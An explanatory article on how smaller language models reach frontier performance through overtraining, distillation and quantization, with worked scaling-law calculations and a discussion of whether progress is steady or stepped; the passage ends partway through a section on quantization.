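# Model shrinking, distillation, and whether language-model progress is steady or comes in jumps

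## Model size, capability and the shapes a trend can take

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Since about 2022, the best of these models have become far more capable, while the model needed for any given level of performance has become smaller and cheaper to run. *Open-weight models*, a collection of short analyses from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that by August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching the performance of the best models with a lag of a year or less.

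Developers make small models in several ways. They can train a small network for much longer than its size seems to warrant, or train it on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). They can also store a finished model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization) or cut parts out of it (pruning). Forecasts depend on whether the resulting progress is steady or comes in jumps. If the size needed for a given score falls by a similar fraction every month, the past trend is a fair guide to next year. If most of the fall came from two or three breakthroughs, the trend is a less reliable guide because it averages over events that may not repeat.

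### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. For every token the network multiplies each parameter by a signal and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two arithmetic operations per parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, built on this the estimates that researchers still use. Processing one token with N parameters takes about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again, so each training token takes 6N. With D training tokens:

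training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and the trained model uses about 140 billion operations for each token it processes or generates.

The short formulas leave out the compute needed to compare each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, where this makes little difference. On their fuller formula, a model as wide as Chinchilla uses as much compute for these comparisons as for its parameters once the text reaches about 98,000 tokens. For a system that reads long files, 2N per token is therefore a lower bound.

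Both formulas also assume that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a minority of them. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes how a mixture-of-experts model replaces certain layers with a large set of sub-networks, called experts, and uses a small router to send each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and there are far fewer of them than the model has in total. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026).

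The compute formulas require the active parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model released in December 2024, has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ listed in Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of open models. Using the total count would give a figure eighteen times too high. However, *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the parameters must fit in memory, even if only a few are used for each token. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be cheap to run in a data centre but far too big for a laptop, and a claim that models have shrunk is incomplete unless it specifies total or active parameters.

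### Loss, and how to divide a training budget

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the right token.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in size, data and compute. When data is plentiful, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and gave the law the form now in general use:

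L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can get below. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues got the constants somewhat wrong because their fitting program stopped too early and the paper printed rounded values. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the data points off a published chart and refitted the law, getting E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The individual constants are uncertain (the standard error of B is more than half its value), but the fitted curve follows the data closely.

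Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, the law gives it a size penalty of 0.05 nats and a data penalty of 0.13, for a total of 0.18. Chinchilla used about the same training compute, but its penalties are 0.08 each, for a total of 0.16.

Compute-optimal training chooses N and D to minimize the loss for a fixed value of 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most new compute into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the steps taken during training), which the earlier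 team had kept the same for short and long runs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind Hoffmann's analysis were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that refitting with each interpretation still gave a ratio of about 20.

### Paying for a smaller model with more training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer with millions of users also needs compute to serve them, at 2N operations per token, and only a smaller N reduces that figure. Because the scaling law adds a penalty for small size to a penalty for limited data, more data can make up for missing parameters. Training past the compute-optimal ratio so that the model can be smaller is called overtraining.

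The table works this out with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. All three models have the same loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Tokens served before the smaller model is cheaper overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | – |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 5.2 | 24 trillion |

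According to the equation, matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size takes only 30% more training compute, but a quarter-size model takes four times as much compute as the half-size one. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough to match Chinchilla, because the loss due to model size alone exceeds Chinchilla's loss from size and data combined.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, asked how a developer can reach a given loss with the least total compute, counting both training and all the inference the model will ever do. They calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime, would save 17% of the total by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. They took their constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, which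 makes the exact percentage doubtful but not the conclusion that the smaller model saves compute. They also trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. At the highest ratios loss was still falling, but more slowly than a law fitted at ordinary ratios predicts, so the last row of the table probably makes the smallest model look better than it is.

Developers have moved a long way in this direction. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 286 tokens per parameter in 2023. Epoch AI reported that by August 2025 the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Here too, the result depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model released in July 2025, was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5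 per total parameter, so it is heavily overtrained by the first count and slightly undertrained by the second. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) applies the rule of 20 to active parameters, a convention carried over from models without experts.

Letting a model make several attempts at each problem further strengthens the case for small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed the inference compute at one pass through Chinchilla, enough for ten attempts by a model a tenth the size. They found that the best choice of model to train shifts far into overtraining. But their own models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and their measure counts a problem as solved if any one attempt is right, which helps a user only if there is some way to recognise the right answer.

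### What "progress" can refer to

Loss is convenient for theory, but most claims about progress concern benchmarks, which are scored sets of fixed test questions. Sardana and colleagues found that loss closely tracked average performance over a broad set of tasks, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) also reports that average error across many tasks is predictable. Results on single tasks are noisier than these averages.

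Writers often conflate three measurements. The frontier is the best score that any model has reached by a given date. The best score at a fixed size is the highest among models with the same number of parameters, such as 7 billion. The size needed for a fixed score is the number of parameters in the smallest model that reaches that score. Capability density, which measures performance per parameter, belongs with the third.

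The highest score and the size needed for a given score can change at quite different rates in the same month. Suppose that the best 7-billion-parameter model scores 58 on some test, the best 70-billion-parameter model scores 60, and a new training method adds two points at every size. The highest score rises only from 60 to 62, but the size needed to score 60 falls tenfold, because a tenfold increase in size adds only two points. If it added ten points instead, the new method would cut the size needed by a factor of only 1.6.

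The best score can also jump without any improvement in small models, for example when a company spends ten times more on a larger model that uses no new ideas. The model size needed for a given score falls in steps, because developers release models in only a handful of sizes and the record changes only when somebody publishes a smaller model that reaches that score.

Chinchilla is a real case of a sudden drop in the model size needed for a given score. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, scored 67.6%. The size needed to match Gopher therefore fell at least fourfold in one publication. The frontier rose by less than eight points, but even that was a surprise, because professional-grade forecasters had expected only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*,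 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the new scaling rule was equivalent to a 2- to 4-fold increase in training compute for the largest models of the day.

### Steady progress, steps and plateaus

The shape of a trend depends on the scale used to plot it. Improvements in size and compute multiply, so the natural scale is logarithmic, where equal percentage gains look equal. Choosing a scale for benchmark scores is harder because they stop at 100%, and we can learn little about the models from a curve that flattens just below that. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, has no such ceiling, but its points are calculated with a statistical model, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the institute switched to a different statistical model in November 2026. The apparent size of a jump in index points depends partly on such choices.

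On a given scale, progress is steady if equal periods bring roughly equal gains. A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old rate resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, and a plateau is a stretch with almost no gain. Level shifts and slope changes are easy to confuse but have very different consequences. If a quantity doubles every year, a tenfold level shift puts it permanently at ten times the old trend. A slope change to doubling every six months puts it at ten times the old trend after 3.3 years and a hundred times after 6.6.

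Concentration of gains puts a number on how stepped a record is. For sizes and compute it is the share of the total logarithmic gain that comes from the largest step, or the largest few:

concentration = (sum of the log gains of the largest steps) / (sum of all log gains)

For an index, points take the place of logarithms.

An invented staircase makes this concrete. Reaching some score takes 100 billion parameters at the start. Eleven advances then arrive, one every three months. Ten of them each cut the size needed by a factor of 1.26, which is 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The sixth, in month 18, cuts it tenfold, which is 1.0. By month 33 the size needed is down to 1 billion. The total gain is 2.0, the largest step supplies 1.0 of it, and the concentration is 50%. Eleven equal steps would have given 9%. (Counting raw parameters instead would credit the tenfold advance with 29% of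 the reduction and the very first small one with 21%, merely because it came first.)

Now suppose that somebody checks only once a year:

| Month | Size needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 billion |
| 12 | 40 billion |
| 24 | 2 billion |
| 36 | 1 billion |

Apart from a larger drop in month 18, the size needed halved every nine months. But a straight line through these four points on a logarithmic chart makes the trend look like a smooth exponential that halves every five months. The line accounts for 94% of the variation and misses no point by much more than a factor of two, which most people would attribute to noisy tests. Extending the line gives a 5.4-fold reduction in the following year, whereas small advances alone would bring a 2.5-fold reduction.

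A good fit is weak evidence of steady progress. A straight line still accounts for 91% of the variation in all thirteen quarterly readings, despite the step. The step shows in how the readings depart from the line, drifting further above it until month 15 and then dropping well below it. Four points are too few to show that pattern. Some methods assume from the start that there are no steps. In their main model, Ho and colleagues let training efficiency grow exponentially with the calendar year, which gives a useful average rate but cannot show whether progress was steady or came in jumps.

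Concentration also has a weakness, because it depends on what someone chooses to count as one step. In the yearly readings, the middle year supplies 65% of the gain, up from 50%, only because the intervals are fewer and longer. Product releases have the same effect. A company that holds back five of the small advances and releases them together in one model appears to have made a single threefold leap.

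## How distillation works and how much a teacher adds

Overtraining improves a small model by giving it more text, while distillation uses a larger, already trained model called the teacher. The teacher can supply next-token probabilities, finished text, or a score for each token the small model writes. This choice largely determines what the method costs and who can use it.

### What a teacher's probabilities carry

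Before it produces a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the standard form of distillation, in which a temperature T divides every logit first:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

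Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher T flattens them, which makes the unlikely tokens easier to tell apart.

Take the sentence "She poured the milk into her …" and a vocabulary of three words. The logits are invented.

| | tea | coffee | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training text contains | 100% | 0% | 0% |
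| Teacher's logits | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 4 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |

A student learns from the text alone that the next word was "tea", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" would have been reasonable and "piano" absurd. Suppose two students both give "tea" 88.1%, but one puts nearly all the remainder on "coffee" and the other puts it on "piano". Ordinary training gives both a loss of 0.13 nats, since that loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. Measured against the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, the first student's loss is 0.37 and the second's is 1.08, so training pushes only the second to change.

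With enough text, a student would learn the same thing from ordinary training, because similar sentences in other documents continue with "coffee". The teacher's output provides that information in one example instead of many. Hinton and colleagues argued that because each example carries more information and the training signal varies less between examples, a student can often learn from much less data and at a higher learning rate.

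The usual loss mixes the two signals:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(actual token, student at T = 1) + λ × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i ln q_i, where p_i is the target probability and q_i is the student's. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts. The teacher's influence on each logit is (q_i − p_i) / T, and at high temperatures q_i − p_i itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. The factor T² corrects for this, since raising the temperature would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

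Hinton and colleagues trained a large network (the teacher) and a smaller one (the student) to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. The student made 146 when trained without the teacher, but only 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they increased its bias toward answering "3", though they chose the size of the increase using the test set itself, which inflates the result. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits that resembled one.

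Those were small classifiers, and temperature has turned out to matter less for language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at T = 1. They also found that training only on the teacher's probabilities and ignoring the actual next token (λ = 1) worked about as well as the best mixture of the two. A likely reason temperature matters less is that a digit classifier is almost always certain, whereas the next word of a text is uncertain, so the teacher's probabilities are already soft.

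### Text from the teacher, marks for the student

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's numbers for the whole vocabulary, and in practice the two models must also divide text into the same tokens. Training on text that the teacher has written requires neither. The developer collects the teacher's answers y to a set of prompts x and trains the student on them as on any other text:

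minimize the average of −ln q(y | x), with y written by the teacher

where q(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to the whole answer. Averaged over many samples, this aims at the same target as matching the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, except that each token is now a single draw from them. The draws have to be genuine samples. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's single most likely token, the students became overconfident, and longer training made the overconfidence worse.

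A student trained this way practises only on the teacher's sentences. In use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation closes this gap by letting the student write and having the teacher score every token. The objective is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, taken over text that the student produces:

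minimize the average of ln q(y | x) − ln p(y | x), with y written by the student

Here p(y | x) is the teacher's probability for the same answer. Since the probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, the objective splits into a reward for each token:

r_t = ln p(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln q(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token in position t and y_<t is everything before it. Suppose a student gives "tea" 60%, "coffee" 30% and "piano" 10%, and the teacher has its T = 1 values from the table. If the student writes "tea" the reward is +0.38, for "coffee" it is −0.92, and for "piano" −5.8. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, explain that the exact gradient would also credit each token with the rewards of all later tokens, but that current implementations usually use only the immediate one.

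The direction of the comparison matters for a student too small to copy everything. A student that always wrote "tea" would have a reverse KL of only 0.13 nats, because the teacher also gives "tea" a high probability. Its forward KL, which training on the teacher's text in effect minimizes, would be infinite, because the student never writes "coffee" and the teacher sometimes does. On-policy distillation with reverse KL therefore lets a small model drop alternatives it cannot handle.

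Developers often combine training on a teacher's answers with training on the student's own answers, scored by the teacher. In a recipe from *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student first trains on 20,000 solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. It then writes four answers to each of 50,000 further prompts and learns from the teacher's scores. The teacher is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the student's 4 billion.

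### Distilling reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps are text like any other, so a smaller model can train on them. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek did this with R1, a reasoning model that it had built on DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained existing open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. (Reinforcement learning here means that the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer.)

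They also tested the alternative, running reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps of mathematics, coding and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. The table includes GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model without reasoning training, for comparison.

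| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning alone on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. Reinforcement learning alone did even worse on smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 55.5% for a distilled model of the same size.

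The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, without which the better student could not exist. Models with 32 billion parameters can also score higher than 72.6%. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 81.4% on the same AIME problems for Qwen3-32B, which went through a full course of reasoning training instead of learning from a larger teacher. DeepSeek showed only that one particular reinforcement-learning run produced a much weaker model than training on a strong teacher's text did. DeepSeek released the distilled models together with R1, so a jump at the frontier can reach small models almost at once. The model size needed for a given score then also falls in a jump.

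Alibaba used distillation for the six smaller Qwen3 models, which have from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. These students trained first on text written by larger Qwen3 models, then on text they generated themselves (on-policy), matching the logits of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Compared with the four-stage training used for the flagship models, which included two stages of reinforcement learning, distillation took one tenth of the GPU hours (the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run). It also gave better scores, both on a single attempt and when one correct answer in 64 attempts was enough. The one-tenth figure excludes the compute used to train the larger models, which a company starting with nothing would have to train first.

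*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) supports the same conclusion at much smaller scale. A 1.7-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher went from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. The student used a modified form of on-policy distillation. With the plain form, a student's performance on a set of logic puzzles improved at first, collapsed midway through training, and was still below the teacher's after recovering. The distillation update count excludes the 105 steps of reinforcement learning that the teachers had already been through on the same kind of task.

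Bao and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They used reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics to train five models from one family, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then used each model as a teacher for students of all five sizes, which gave 25 pairs. When teacher and student were the same size, on-policy distillation scored within half a percentage point of direct reinforcement learning at all five sizes. The procedure itself therefore seems to add little to the final score, and any advantage has to come from a more capable teacher.

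In these experiments, a larger teacher helped only up to about the student's own size. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. This is hard to reconcile with the 26 points that DeepSeek's student gained from a far larger teacher, unless the difference in method explains it. On-policy distillation can only grade what the student already writes, whereas text from R1 shows the student long chains of reasoning that it would rarely have produced. That would also explain why Alibaba began with teacher-written text. But Bao and colleagues tested only mathematics, with one family of models and a single run per teacher-student pair, so this explanation is a guess.

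### A scaling law for distillation

The experiments so far concern reasoning, which a model learns late in its training. A teacher can also help from the start, by supplying the target probabilities for the whole of a student's pretraining on general text. Earlier evidence on this conflicted. Google's Gemma models and Nvidia's Minitron (which begins from a pruned model) gained from it, while another team reported worse models than ordinary training gave. Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, set out to settle when it pays. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted a formula to 697 student measurements:

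L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_O))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L_S | student's loss on real text | the prediction |
| L_T | teacher's loss on real text | – |
| L_O | loss of a model of the student's size after ordinary training on as many tokens | – |
| N_S | student's parameters, without those that encode the vocabulary | – |
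| D_S | tokens in the student's training | – |
| A, α | penalty for a small student | 2,243 and 0.321 |
| B, β | penalty for limited text | 24,181 and 0.637 |
| γ | exponent on the two penalties together | 0.764 |
| c₀ | how fast imitation gets harder as the teacher improves | 2.549 |
| d₁ | ratio of L_T to L_O at which the behaviour changes | 1.315 |
| f₁ | width of the transition (smaller is sharper) | 0.090 |
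| c₁ | size of the change in slope | 522.6 |

L_O comes from a separate law for ordinary training, L_O = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ, which is the Chinchilla form with an extra exponent. Its constants are E = 1.220, A = 3,355, α = 0.408, B = 18,186, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452.

The first term, L_T, is the loss a student with unlimited capacity and data would reach, since it would copy the teacher exactly. Everything after the plus sign is the penalty for copying imperfectly. If the teacher is much weaker than the student, the square bracket shrinks this penalty to almost nothing, and the student's loss nearly equals the teacher's. If the teacher is strong, the bracket is close to 1, and the teacher affects the penalty mainly through the factor L_T^(−c₀), which grows as L_T falls because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Both laws reproduce the measurements to within about 1%.

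A better teacher can therefore produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The next table applies the published constants to a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.38 | 2.472 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.18 | 2.453 |
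| 7.75 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.00 | 2.468 |
| 12.6 billion parameters, 512 billion tokens | 1.89 | 2.484 |
| None (ordinary training) | – | 2.484 |

According to the formula, the best teacher in the table is about fourteen times the student's size, and the strongest one doesn't help at all. These differences are about as large as the formula's error, so the decimals are not very reliable, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw the U-shape directly in their measurements. The gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities widened whenever the teacher improved, until the improvement no longer helped the student.

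In this law the teacher's size plays no part except through its loss. A small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one trained briefly, and cheaper to run. On-policy distillation appears to work differently. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the pretraining law assumes a fixed body of text, while in on-policy training the text changes as the student learns. For that case Bao and colleagues fitted a law of their own:

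1 − G = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

G is the student's best accuracy, G_T is the teacher's accuracy, and both sizes are in billions of parameters, with N_T capped at the student's size. Doubling the student's size cuts its errors by about a fifth. If two teachers have the same accuracy but one is twice as large, a student taught by the larger one makes about a fifth more errors. The formula predicted accuracy to within one point for the largest models, which were left out of the fit.

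Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the student is trained with less than a threshold amount of compute or tokens, and the teacher either already exists or has uses beyond training this one student. The threshold rises with the student's size. Past it, ordinary training does better, because real text does not contain the teacher's mistakes and the student can keep learning from it until it reaches the limit of its own size. The second condition follows from counting the compute used to train the teacher. Training a teacher for a single student takes more compute than training that student directly to the same quality.

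### What a teacher costs

The formulas 6ND for training and 2N per token for running a model give the bill for distillation during pretraining:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The terms are the student's training, the teacher's pass over the student's text, and the teacher's training on D_T tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² operations. A single pass of a 70-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³, more than three times as many. The teacher's pass takes more compute than the student's training whenever the teacher has more than three times the student's parameters. A mixture-of-experts teacher such as DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, would need about half as much compute for the pass as the 70-billion-parameter teacher.

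Training the teacher takes even more compute. If it took as much as Chinchilla, which was the same size, the whole process for one student would take 18 times as much compute as training the student alone. If ten such students shared the teacher and a stored copy of its probabilities, each student's share of the total would be 2.7 times the compute for its own training. Storing the full probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes each, would take about 200 petabytes for a trillion tokens of text. Developers can instead store probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, a shortcut that Busbridge and colleagues also examined.

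Training the student on 1 trillion tokens with an existing teacher, including the teacher's pass over the text, takes as much compute as training the student alone on 4.3 trillion. Extended to these sizes, the Apple formulas give the student a loss of 1.914 after ordinary training on 1 trillion tokens, 1.897 with the teacher, and 1.872 after ordinary training on 4.3 trillion. A developer who already has the teacher would therefore do better to train the student on more text without it, if enough good text is available. When the teacher's probabilities require no extra compute, they reduce the loss by 0.057 nats at 140 billion tokens but by only 0.016 at 1 trillion. All of these numbers lie well outside the range of the experiments, and they concern only loss on web text.

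Distilling reasoning takes far less compute because it uses much less text. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 8,800 tokens each, as R1's answers did on a set of competition problems, they would total about 7 billion tokens. Generating them would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/200 of the compute for the teacher's pass in the pretraining example. Counting discarded samples would raise that figure somewhat.

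Who can distil depends on the method. Distilling throughout pretraining suits large developers, which own a strong teacher, need it anyway as a product, and can spread its cost over a family of smaller models. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has just written, so it works best when the teacher is open-weight or belongs to the same company as the student. Anyone, including competitors trying to catch up, can train on a teacher's text if they can download it or pay for access to the model.

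Distillation can also be unintentional. DeepSeek reported that some web pages in the training data of R1's base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek had not deliberately included these answers. As the web fills with model-written text, it gets harder to distinguish ordinary training from distillation and to estimate how much of the progress in small models comes from larger ones.

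### Students that beat their teachers

Students sometimes outperform their teachers, which an exact copy could not do. Busbridge and colleagues saw this when the student was larger than the teacher, and only for a limited amount of training. With enough of the teacher's output, the student's loss rose back to the teacher's level. The student seems to learn the general pattern from a moderate amount of output, smoothing over the teacher's errors, and to copy those errors too after seeing much more.

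In the mathematics experiments of Bao and colleagues, every student larger than its teacher outscored it. Their 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, whose own score cannot have been much above 41%. The student must have gained most of that ability in pretraining, and the small teacher's feedback brought it out. Developers can therefore run the compute-heavy reinforcement learning once, on a small model, and transfer the result to larger ones. But the same student reached 87.3% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, almost ten points higher. Every chain that passed the skill up through intermediate sizes scored lower than direct transfer from the smallest teacher.

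A variant of the method compares the teacher with its version from before reinforcement learning and rewards the student only for what that training changed. Bao and colleagues found that this variant helped most when the teacher was smaller than the student. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) applies a similar correction with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

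Much smaller students beat their teachers less often, and on narrower tasks. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with its modified method outscored an 8-billion-parameter teacher that solved 64.5% of the logic puzzles. Because this skill fits in such a small model, the result doesn't suggest that the student could match the teacher on other tasks. None of DeepSeek's distilled models matched R1 on any of the four tests in the table above, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

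### Where imitation falls short

Distillation can transfer some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but only half as many programming problems, and it scored 16 points lower on graduate-level science. It had learned to work through competition mathematics, which needs little outside knowledge. Science questions draw on facts, and training on a teacher's reasoning adds few of those to a model with little room to store them. Because the student trailed GPT-4o on two of the four tests, its mathematics results alone don't show that the size needed to match GPT-4o has fallen to 1.5 billion parameters.

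Students also copy their teachers' mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) measures a student's agreement with its teacher separately for cases where the teacher is right and cases where it is wrong. In very small models trained on Shakespeare's plays, making the student ten times wider raised agreement about 2.4-fold where the teacher was right, and by much more where it was wrong. It is unknown whether this holds for large models, but it fits Busbridge and colleagues' finding that training on too much of a weak teacher's output lowers a student's performance back to the teacher's level.

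On-policy training has a similar problem. In the runs where Bao and colleagues saw a student's mathematical accuracy peak and then decline, the teacher's score for the student kept improving throughout, because the student's answers were becoming more probable under the teacher even as fewer of them were correct. The decline was clearest with the smallest teachers. A developer who tracked only the teacher's score would have stopped training too late.

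## How quantization and pruning shrink a trained model

Quantization and pruning act on the weights of an existing network, whereas distillation trains a new, smaller one. Weights are the parameters that multiply a signal, and they make up nearly all of a network's parameters.

### From a weight to its rounded value

Developers have usually trained models in a 16-bit format such as BF16, which gives each number two bytes. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization lays out a grid of allowed values and rounds every weight to the nearest one. In the simplest scheme the grid consists of whole numbers multiplied by a scale s:

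k = round(w / s), ŵ = s × k

Here w is the original weight, k is the whole number the computer stores, and ŵ is the value it uses in place of w. Suppose k runs from −7 to 7 and the largest weight is 0.70. With a scale of 0.10, k = 7 represents 0.70. A weight of 0.23 is 2.3 steps from zero, so the computer stores 2 and uses 0.20.

The scale s is also the step size. Rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −s/2 and s/2, so their variance (the average squared error) is about s²/12. In the example, the variance is 0.00083 and the typical error is 0.029. Removing one bit doubles the step size, which quadruples the variance.

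A single unusually large weight, or outlier, can make the grid too coarse for the other weights. If one weight is 7.0, the step has to grow from 0.10 to 1.0, and every weight between -0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero. Quantization methods therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Groups typically hold 128 weights (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*), so an outlier affects only the 127 others in its group. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds 0.125 bits of storage per weight.

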